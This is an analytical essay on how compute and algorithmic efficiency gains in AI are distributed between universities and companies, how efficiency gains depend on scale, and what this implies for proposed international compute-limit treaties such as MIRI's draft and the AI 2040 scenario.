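These figures depend on what "notable" means. Stanford HAI uses a list from Epoch AI, whose staff select by hand models that advanced the state of the art, had historical significance or attracted many citations. Besiroglu and colleagues describe an earlier version of the criteria that also admitted models with many users or a prominent application. Because this favours companies, which already have customers, they left out models that qualified only on those grounds, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, and still found the steep fall in the university share.

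The remaining criteria also favour large budgets, since a lab can often set a record by training a bigger model. They don't measure who had the ideas. A count of models would credit Kimi K2 to Moonshot AI, although its optimiser came from Keller Jordan and its mixture-of-experts design built on work at Google. It would leave out FlashAttention and GPTQ, because neither is a model. It can also count one design several times if a company releases it in several versions, which probably accounts for part of OpenAI's total.

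### Papers

Universities produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and companies produced 11.5%, according to Stanford HAI, which excluded papers with unknown affiliations. Government institutions and nonprofits produced most of the rest. The total of about 258,000 publications includes work on topics from robotics to medical imaging, and much of it is unrelated to making training more efficient.

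In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined about 6,500 papers on foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The papers came from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Of these papers, 4,851 had a senior author at a university and 1,425 had one at a company. Only 13.3% dealt with pre-training, while nearly half dealt with running finished models, so most of these researchers were studying models that somebody else had already trained.

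Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) classified AI preprints by author affiliation. University-only papers made up 62% of the preprints with known affiliations in 2021 and 65% in 2025, so the boom in language models hardly changed the balance. Joint university-industry papers were less common than they would be if authors chose their collaborators at random. But over a third of the 2025 preprints had unknown affiliations. When they checked 50 of these by hand, 62% came from universities and 30% were joint.

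| Count | Universities | Companies | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 1% | 92% | 5% |
| AI publications, 2024 (Stanford HAI) | 68% | 11% | Not given |
| Foundation-model papers, 2022–2024 (Hao and colleagues) | 74% | 22% | Assigned by senior author |
| AI preprints with known affiliations, 2025 (Maganur and Kejriwal) | 65% | 9% | 26% |

Universities have a high share overall, but they differ greatly from one another. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. Their starting point was 2012, when AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and researchers realised how well neural networks could learn on GPUs. That realisation changed AI far more than it changed other parts of computer science, so Ahmed and Wahed used the other conferences to estimate how many AI papers each group would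 have published without it.

Large technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than this estimate, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201st to 300th published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301st to 500th published five fewer. Based on an analysis of the papers' wording, Ahmed and Wahed attribute the gap between the big companies and the lower-ranked universities partly to compute. But rich institutions can also hire the most sought-after researchers, and companies have data that universities lack, and the study can't cleanly separate these advantages. The top universities gained almost as much as the companies, so the main division after 2012 was as much between rich and poor institutions as between industry and academia.

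### The hardware behind a typical paper

Most published research uses little hardware. The median paper in Hao and colleagues' sample used four GPUs. The average was 46, because a few papers used far more. The most common chip was the A100.

In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) searched 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences for the type and number of GPUs, and used the largest setup each paper mentioned. Median hardware capacity rose from about 91 TFLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, equal to four A100s. Eight H100s have more than six times that capacity. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that reported a GPU count used nine or more.

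The median project in Hao and colleagues' survey of authors lasted 123 days. Four A100s running for all of that time at 40% utilisation would do 5.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about as much as was used to train the largest Mamba model. Most projects probably used much less, because research groups spend a lot of time writing code and analysing results while their chips are idle.

Studies disagree about whether teams with company authors use more hardware. In papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, Besiroglu and colleagues found that these teams reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams. About 30% of the company teams had better equipment than the best-equipped university team. Chen and colleagues also found more hardware behind papers with company authors, but Hao and colleagues found no significant difference. One reason may be that Hao and colleagues classified papers by the senior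 author's employer, so a professor's paper counted as a university paper even if the professor worked with a company and used its cluster.

### Hardware and citations

The best-equipped papers have a much larger share of the hardware than of the citations. Chen and colleagues ranked papers from 2020 to 2023 by hardware capacity, and the top fifth in each year had 84 to 90% of the capacity but 27 to 32% of the citations. If hardware and citations were unrelated, these papers would have received about 20%.

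Of the best-equipped papers, 14.5% were among the most cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the others. But the others still made up over 70% of the most cited papers, because there were four times as many of them.

Papers on language models may both use more GPUs and attract more citations because the subject is popular. Chen and colleagues therefore used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. In simplified form, they fitted

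P = β log₁₀(H) + other factors

where P is a paper's citation percentile among papers on the same topic from the same year, and H is its hardware capacity. The other factors include the conference, the number of authors and the number of organisations involved. Because of the logarithm, β is the change in percentile that goes with ten times as much hardware. For 2,194 papers, β was 3.52, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.27 to 5.77. A paper that used ten A100s would therefore rank about three and a half places higher out of 100 than a similar paper that used one.

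R² measures how much of the variation between papers the whole formula explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Adding hardware raised it by 0.0042, or less than half a percentage point. This is consistent with an average shift of 3.5 places, which is small because the citation ranks of papers on the same topic range over all 100 places. Knowing which GPUs a paper used would therefore help very little in predicting its rank.

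The connection looks stronger in raw citation counts, where ten times the hardware was associated with 61% more expected citations. A few very popular papers strongly influence this figure, while a percentile treats the top paper the same whether it has 500 citations or 5,000. When a different percentile compared papers across a broader field, the effect fell to 1.26 places and could have been zero.

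These figures don't show what would happen if a group got more GPUs, because well-known researchers tend to attract both hardware and citations. When Chen and colleagues accounted for the authors' earlier success and their institutions' visibility, the association fell slightly, from 3.13 to 2.74 places among papers with enough data. But the number of GPUs is a rough measure of compute because it leaves out how long they ran, and rough measures usually make an association look weaker than it is. The data also include only finished papers, so they leave out ideas that groups gave up because they lacked the resources to test them.

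AI papers with company authors seem to receive more citations than hardware alone would predict. Cottier and colleagues cite an earlier finding that these papers receive about twice as many citations as others. By Chen's estimate, the fivefold hardware advantage at NeurIPS would correspond to only about 40% more citations. Company papers therefore seem to benefit from other things too, such as famous authors, publicity or access to unreleased models, although the two figures come from different fields and years.

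University papers dominate the top of the AI citation rankings. Stanford HAI counted 19 company papers among the 100 most cited of 2022 and only six among those of 2024. It counts joint papers separately, so company researchers contributed to more papers than these figures show. Google alone appeared on seven of the 2024 papers, at least one of which must have been joint.

### Why citations don't measure efficiency gains

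Citations measure how often other authors mention a paper. A popular test or dataset can be cited thousands of times without saving any compute, and engineers can use a faster GPU program every day without ever writing a paper that cites it. A new model can also become a subject of research. By 2021, about 3% of NeurIPS papers studied Google's BERT or its close relatives, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. BERT has many citations partly because university groups could download it.

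NTK-aware scaling, Muon and rotary embeddings first appeared in online posts, not papers. A count of conference papers would miss them or credit them to whoever wrote the first formal paper. Barnett's catalogue avoids some of these problems because it starts from the methods that large models use.

Universities' share of all papers is also a poor guide to their share of efficiency research. Besiroglu and colleagues compared leading language-processing papers and found that those from companies often dealt with parallel training, memory use and training stability, while those from universities hardly ever did. A university group did important work in this area with FlashAttention, but most people who publish on these topics probably work at companies.

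### What authors and companies leave out

Hao and colleagues asked 229 first authors what hardware they had used. For 140 papers, they could compare the answer with the number of GPUs reported in the published text.

| Authors' answer | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used more GPUs than the paper said | 65 | 46.4% |
| Used the same number | 54 | 38.6% |
| Used fewer | 21 | 15.0% |

Some authors had run experiments that they left out of their papers. Others had used several setups and reported only the one that ran most of the experiments. The authors were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field, but they support the view that published compute is usually a lower limit. They don't show how much compute was missing, because an author who reported four GPUs but used eight may have run the extra four for an afternoon or for months.

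Most papers didn't report the number of GPUs used. Hao and colleagues found it in only 16.5% of the papers. The true share is probably higher, because they searched the text with a language model, which found GPU numbers in 116 of the papers from the survey, while human readers found them in 172. Reporting has improved. Chen and colleagues found both the type and the number of GPUs in about 15% of language-processing papers from 2020 and 49% of those from 2025.

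Even complete hardware reporting would miss a growing share of compute, because many researchers now query a company's model over the internet and need no GPUs of their own. The model runs on the company's chips, which aren't listed in the paper.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the parameter count, training data size or training time for several of their biggest models. By Stanford HAI's count, 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came without their training code, and only four had fully open-source code. In 2020, about as many notable models had fully open-source code as came without training code.

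Companies were already less likely than universities to release code with the papers they published. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models. About 81% of the university-only teams had released their code, and the study's statistical model implies a rate of about 49% for company-only teams.

Companies in general still write papers, however. Maganur and Kejriwal identified 729 company-only preprints from 2021 and 2,594 from 2025. The secrecy mainly concerns the most capable models and how their developers train them, where new efficiency methods would be most valuable.

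Corporate secrecy makes it harder to trace where ideas came from. If a company finds a better training method and keeps it secret, and a university group publishes the same method a year later, the university gets the credit in the public record. If companies keep more of their methods secret, the university share of known innovations rises even if universities invent no more than before.

### Researchers who move to companies

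Companies' lead in AI comes from people as well as chips. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry. By 2020, nearly 70% did, according to Brookings, compared with 30 to 40% in the life sciences over the same period. Companies also hired professors, and the number leaving American computer science departments each year had grown eightfold since 2006. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors who left North American universities for large companies between 2004 and 2018.

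These moves make it hard to say which sector an idea came from. Triton moved with Philippe Tillet from Harvard to OpenAI, and Tri Dao worked on FlashAttention at universities and at a company. Bibliographic databases record only the affiliations listed on each paper, and Hao and colleagues used only the first one listed for the senior author. A student who spends a summer at a company may publish under its name, even though a university provided most of the student's training.

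Researchers' moves to companies also make it harder to tell how much compute contributes to invention. If the best researchers go to companies, companies will publish better ideas even when the experiments need only a few GPUs. Some of those researchers moved for the compute and others for the pay, and the counts don't separate the two groups.

### Public computers for researchers

Governments have begun to offer universities more compute, though the amounts are small compared with what companies spend. The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computers, data and models from public agencies and companies. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to end in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that it is becoming permanent.

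The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) helped about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*). The San Diego Supercomputer Center will now run the programme with $35 million over five years. That money is for management and user support. It can't pay for research or new hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), other agencies and more than 25 private partners provide the computers.

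In August 2026, NSF also announced $100 million for state and regional AI centres. OpenAI was expected to spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, or roughly $100 million every four days. In 2023, a government task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a much larger NAIRR.

Britain's AI Research Resource has two supercomputers, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol. The government put £250 million into this first stage (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*) and has since promised more than £1 billion to make the system twenty times larger by 2030. In Canada, researchers' demand for GPUs on the national computing platform grew 25-fold in about a decade, and Brookings reported in 2023 that the platform had recently met only 20% of that demand.

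Such programmes can pay for many small experiments, but they can't give a university group a cluster anywhere near the size of a leading company's. If the American centres spent all $100 million on renting H100s at $1.50 to $3 an hour, they could give between 480 and 950 groups eight GPUs each for a year. They will also pay for data and training, so the number of groups will be lower.

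## How much of each gain appears only at large scale

Some methods save far more compute in very large training runs than in small ones, so a group can discover a method on eight GPUs and still get little of its benefit. Counting inventors and their hardware doesn't measure this difference. If most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from such methods, small labs have gained less than the usual estimates of the rate of progress suggest.

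### A 22,000-fold gain and the parts that explain it

The best-known estimate of the overall rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a scaling law to the historical scores of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In this law, the errors from limited model size and limited data also shrink by a fixed percentage every year. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is about a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period.

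The fit assumes that progress depends only on the date. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the slope of the scaling law changes, and these predicted held-out results almost as well (an R² of 0.88 to 0.91, against 0.91 for the main version). It is therefore unclear from the historical scores whether progress came from a steady stream of inventions or from a few that help more as compute budgets grow. The fit also assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated, and calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

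Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each step | Normalising after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
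| Rotary position embedding | Fixed position markers | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | GeLU, an earlier activation function | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | The 2017 schedule | Under 1.05 |

Even these gains overlap, so testing components one at a time exaggerates what each contributed. When the team replaced four components at once to approximate a Transformer of 2017, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the older one, although the individual gains multiply to 3.55. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

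Including the switch from LSTMs, the measured total gain was 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenizers still left the total below 100-fold, with a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

### Two curves with different slopes

The team then trained whole families of models: Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each family, they took the lowest error reached at each level of compute C and fitted the curve

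L − 1.9 = A / C^α

where 1.9 is their estimate of the error that no model can avoid.

| Family | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer, 2017 style | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Transformer, modern | 86.2 | 0.093 |

A hundred times more compute cuts the LSTM's avoidable error by 27% and the 2017-style Transformer's by 34%. The difference looks small, but it compounds. Suppose the Transformer uses C. The LSTM matches it with an amount C′ for which

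39.7 / C′^0.067 = 74.9 / C^0.089

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the Transformer's gain:

C′/C = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.328 / 13,000

Because the two exponents differ, the gain grows about 4.5-fold with every hundredfold increase in compute. If they were equal, C would cancel and the gain would be the same at every scale.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Error above 1.9 | LSTM's compute for the same error | Gain | Transformer's time on eight H100s |
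|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.82 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 | 3 seconds |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.87 | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62 | 5 minutes |
| 10²⁰ | 1.24 | 2.8 × 10²² | 280 | 9 hours |
| 10²² | 0.83 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 | 5 weeks |

Gundlach and colleagues report that the modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at an error of 3.4 above the floor and 29 at an error of 2.5. They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute budget of a notable model in 2023.

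| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by Kaplan's law | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and later refinements | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply: two tenfold gains make a hundredfold gain, and each deserves half the credit. The first two changes depend on scale, so scale-dependent methods account for 88% of the total. (The figure of 91% in *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* comes from an older version of the paper and refers to 2025 budgets.)

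At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the innovations together may improve efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, would give. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that builders of large models have gained far more from new algorithms than builders of small ones.

That is true of the sizes they compare, but a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP is tiny. Their 2023 compute budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would take eight H100s about seven weeks. A lab with one modern server could therefore get most of the 3,360-fold gain, if the extrapolation holds. It would miss only the further growth in the gain between that budget and the 10²⁷ FLOP of the largest current runs.

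### The rebalancing gain

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from replacing Kaplan's sizing rule with Chinchilla's by assuming that the Chinchilla formula is correct and working out how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's rule. This gain has no exponent of its own. Their formula puts it at about 1× at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the two rules recommend similar models, rising to 3.4× at 10²² and 18× at 10²⁴.

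They used the constants from DeepMind's third method, but Besiroglu's team at Epoch AI later found that those constants were wrong. With the corrected constants, the gain falls from 3.7 to about 2.4 at the 2023 budget and from 18 to about 8 at 10²⁴ FLOP. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 2 to 4 for the largest models of their time. The total of 3,360 would stay the same because the calculation splits one combined gain between Chinchilla and the Transformer, so reducing Chinchilla's share increases the Transformer's. The calculation also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, though for many models outsiders don't know what rule the developers followed.

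### Why measured progress depends on the baseline

Suppose nobody had invented anything after 2017, and developers had trained the same Transformer with 4.1 times more compute each year. By the formula above, its gain over the LSTM would have risen by 59% a year. The algorithm would not have changed, yet researchers would have reported rapid algorithmic improvement if they used LSTMs as the baseline, and none if they used the previous year's Transformer.

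Gundlach and colleagues make the same comparison for a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. They assume that mixture-of-experts gives the same twofold gain over dense Transformers at every size, so efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't rise relative to dense Transformers. The second figure is probably too low, because the Ant Group experiments suggest that the gain grows with compute. If it does, efficiency relative to dense Transformers would rise by about 15% a year.

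Published rates also look contradictory partly because they start from different baselines. Ho's records begin with the recurrent networks of 2012, so his threefold annual rate includes the Transformer's growing lead over them. Patel and Han's rate of 1.57-fold a year, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, starts from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer. It also comes from small runs, which may not show gains at larger sizes.

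A forecast needs a baseline too. A threefold annual gain over the methods of 2012 is weak evidence of how much better next year's methods will be than this year's at the same budget.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

By the 6ND formula, the largest Transformer in the scaling runs took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest LSTM about 10¹⁷. The 2023 budget is 65,000 times the Transformer figure. The LSTM curve has to extend much further, to the point where an LSTM would match a Transformer trained on that budget. That would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than a hundred million times the largest LSTM run and more than anyone has used, or is likely to use, to train an LSTM.

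Small changes in slope therefore change the total gain greatly. When the team made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without holding any measured point fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The second range overstates the uncertainty because it includes curves that don't fit the measured results. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total in all these cases, so their 88% share is more robust than the total gain of 3,360.

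The models' small size is also a problem, because error might fall at a different rate in a large LSTM. The largest LSTM tested has 20.5 million parameters, and 19.3 million of them are in the embedding table, which stores 384 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. That leaves little more than a million for the recurrent network, where a large LSTM would have most of its parameters. Embedding tables had already led Kaplan's team to wrong exponents in models much larger than these.

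The LSTM may also have been trained with worse settings than the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues tuned its learning rate as carefully as the Transformer's and checked that a second layer didn't help. But they took most other settings from a 2017 study and passed the error signal back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer learned from all 128. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope, and that researchers needed years to learn how to scale Transformers well.

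Other estimates of the Transformer's gain at 2017 budgets are mostly lower. The fitted curves give a factor of about 77. Sanderson and colleagues estimated a factor of 20 to 50 from the original translation results, and Ho and colleagues estimated 3 to 46 from historical scores. The comparison with the best earlier single translation network gave a factor of only about 6, but translation networks in 2017 already used attention, so that network was a stronger baseline than a plain LSTM.

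The experiments don't cover data or post-training. The 3,360-fold total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho's 22,000, and better data could account for much of the difference. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year before its essay without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do, but both explanations can be true, since a better dataset may also change the slope.

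### Testing which methods need scale

Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, had suggested the distinction before Gundlach's team measured it. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at all sizes, and compute-dependent if it helps small models little or even harms them but helps large ones a lot. They used published results to classify the Transformer, mixture-of-experts, sparse attention (in which each token looks at only some of the earlier ones) and multi-query attention (in which all heads share one set of keys and values) as compute-dependent. They then tested several methods in small copies of GPT-2, training each for 50,000 steps.

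| Method | Their category | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| These two and FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

This is weak support for the theory. The experiment didn't include the Transformer or mixture-of-experts, which account for the large gains in their survey. The two compute-dependent methods it did include never got above 1, so the results show that they did less harm as compute grew, but not yet that they helped. Multi-query attention is meant to save memory when a model generates text, not to improve training, and an engineer can calculate that saving for a model of any size without training one.

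The numbers are also internally inconsistent. In the larger model, both methods reached a lower error than the baseline within the same number of steps, which should give a gain above 1 by the team's own definition. The supposedly independent methods also lost much of their advantage when the model roughly doubled in size, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

Josephson, one of the team, estimates that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. He also concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, and the two biggest examples contradict it. The first Transformers and the mixture-of-experts model that beat the best LSTM in 2017 clearly outperformed their rivals in experiments that eight H100s could repeat within four hours. Companies later used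 far more compute to find out how much better the two methods could get.

Josephson reports a similar objection from Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer labs can afford runs at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal effects that an independent researcher would miss.

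### What a small experiment can reveal

Gundlach and colleagues also warn that researchers could overlook scale-dependent methods, which may look modest in small tests. Their own experiment is a counterexample, because three days on eight V100s, which together have about the capacity of one H100, were enough to show that the Transformer's curve is steeper.

The Transformer's lead was easy to detect because it was large from the start. A hypothetical method might have a gain of 1.1× at 10¹⁸ FLOP that grows by a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute, reaching about 5× at 10²⁵ FLOP. A lab that tested it only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would probably drop it, because a badly chosen learning rate can change the result by much more than 10%, as the Stanford comparison of optimisers showed.

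A lab that tested the same method at several sizes would see a gain of 0.7 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 1.1 at 10¹⁸ and 1.7 at 10²⁰. The largest of these runs takes nine hours on eight H100s. The lab would notice the rise if it tuned both the method and the baseline well at every size, which takes many more runs. It would miss a method that only starts to help above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody knows how many such methods exist.

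More compute also makes up for mediocre research. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026. Even a clumsy first version might then beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, instead of the 1,000 a well-designed one would reach, and its inventors would almost certainly notice. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same flaws might wipe out the whole advantage.

### Differences between companies

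A later study from MIT seems at first to point the other way. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found that better methods mattered most for smaller models. In simplified form, they fitted

ln(y / (1 − y)) = 0.79 log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

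where y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the left side, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. The other terms measure what compute doesn't explain, and the team converted them into equivalent amounts of compute.

Progress shared by the whole field increased compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods. Microsoft, the most efficient developer, got about 60 times as much from its compute as the typical small developer, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Within a single company, after adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th.

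Compute still accounted for most of the fitted performance of the very best models, with a share of 77% for Llama 2 70B, the leader of the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the leader of the last. But the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

These results are compatible with Gundlach's. Nearly all the models from 2022 onwards were Transformers, so the largest scale-dependent gain was already in the baseline. Mertens and colleagues also gave each period one efficiency factor for models of every size, so their formula couldn't have detected a gain that grows with compute. They list "teacher models" as a possible source of a developer's advantage, but they count only the compute of the model itself. Part of the 8,000-fold drop may therefore come from leaving out the compute used to train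 the teachers.

### Gains that shrink

Some methods help small models most. In the Stanford optimiser tests, Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) argues that data filtering may eventually become useless.

With little compute, developers can train a model on only part of the available text, so filtered text works best. With more compute, they run out of filtered text and have to repeat it, which is one reason Patel and Han suspected that filtering helps large models less.

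The Stanford group tested this on random samples of the Common Crawl web archive. Their smallest sample had 670 million tokens. RefinedWeb, a widely used set of filters, kept 13% of it, and the stricter DCLM-Baseline kept 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. The group trained models of several sizes on the raw text and on each filtered version, making many passes through the text. A model with 15 million parameters did worse on the raw text than on most of the filtered versions, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the raw text.

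Large models benefited even from pages whose words the group had shuffled into random order. A model with 330 million parameters performed better with these pages added to its training data than without them. A shuffled page about France still puts "Paris" near "France", and a large enough model can apparently learn from that without picking up the scrambled grammar.

The compute needed for raw text to beat RefinedWeb rises quickly as the collection grows. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on raw text needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample to beat one trained on the sample's RefinedWeb version, but about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, those runs took about 4 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Mohri and colleagues project that for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, raw text would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousand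 times the compute of the largest runs of 2026.

This projection also extrapolates a long way, from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times larger. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models and synthetic text, either of which could move the crossing point. But even if it is wrong by a factor of a thousand, filtering would still help at 10²⁶ FLOP, far more compute than a lab with eight GPUs could use to train a model.

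## What the record implies if every lab were small

A lab with eight GPUs today can download models from much larger companies and read their papers. Some proposals for international agreements would make every lab small, or would slow the search for better algorithms while compute keeps growing. Whether they would work depends partly on how much past progress could have happened without large labs.

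### A draft treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP

The most detailed proposal comes from Barnett's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which Barnett coauthored, contains a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability until researchers can do so safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as one example of what governments could sign, and the drafters acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet.

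| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training, including any further training of older models | Over 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training run | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed techniques |
| Training run | Under 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Connected chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in monitored facilities |

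Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation they do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year, so a lab outside the monitored facilities would need 18 days for a run of 10²² FLOP and five years for one of 10²⁴. (Scher and colleagues put the first figure at about a week, which is right only if the chips run at full speed.)

The hardware limit matters more for research than the limit on single runs. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP every 25 minutes, or about 21,000 a year. A treaty that capped only the size of each run would keep such a company's models small but still let it run a huge number of experiments.

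The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, distributed training that could escape monitoring, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal.

Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for this one. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, inspectors will have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps, and one estimate they cite puts the Transformer alone at two years of ordinary progress. Finally, researchers might find an approach other than deep learning that needs far less compute.

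### AI 2040 and the reverse plan

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes nearly the opposite approach. The scenario, which Axios' *First look* reported on in July 2026, describes an agreement that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies would keep building larger models, while the participating countries would try to get most of the improvement from compute instead of new algorithms.

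Forethought notes that the scenario lets training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² in 2035. According to the passages quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, the countries would limit growth in total compute to fourfold a year, which would still give the United States 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. Companies could study new algorithms but would have to publish them, and the countries would decide which ones were too dangerous to use.

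Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that this would make a breakdown of the agreement more dangerous. If AI systems can improve AI software on their own, more chips would let them do it faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute speeds this up about fivefold, so a hundredfold increase by 2033 would speed it up about 25-fold. Forethought leans towards the reverse plan, in which countries stop adding hardware and let software advance slowly, though it concedes that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware.

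In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, someone who had worked on the scenario for months suggested a similar variant, in which governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute and expect algorithms to keep improving, but more slowly. The commenter guessed that this would often gain 15 to 30 years. Another commenter feared that researchers would publish an algorithm good enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, whatever governments did about data centres.

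### Reasons to expect progress to continue

All 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue used less than 10²⁴ FLOP in their published experiments, and about two thirds used less than 10²². Most would therefore have needed no approval under the draft's training limits, though its research ban would have covered many of them.

A cap on each lab also leaves a lot of compute in the world as a whole. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. If 10,000 of them had sixteen H100s each, together they could do 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP of experiments a year, more than a thousand times the total in Barnett's catalogue. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by forbidding owners from breaking up large clusters to escape monitoring, but a looser treaty might allow it.

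A shortage of compute may also change what researchers work on. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that labs with little compute have more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while a company with a huge training run tends to stay with methods it trusts. Its examples are DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention and GRPO. But DeepSeek was short of compute only compared with its rivals. The published experiments on latent attention would take sixteen H100s more than nine months.

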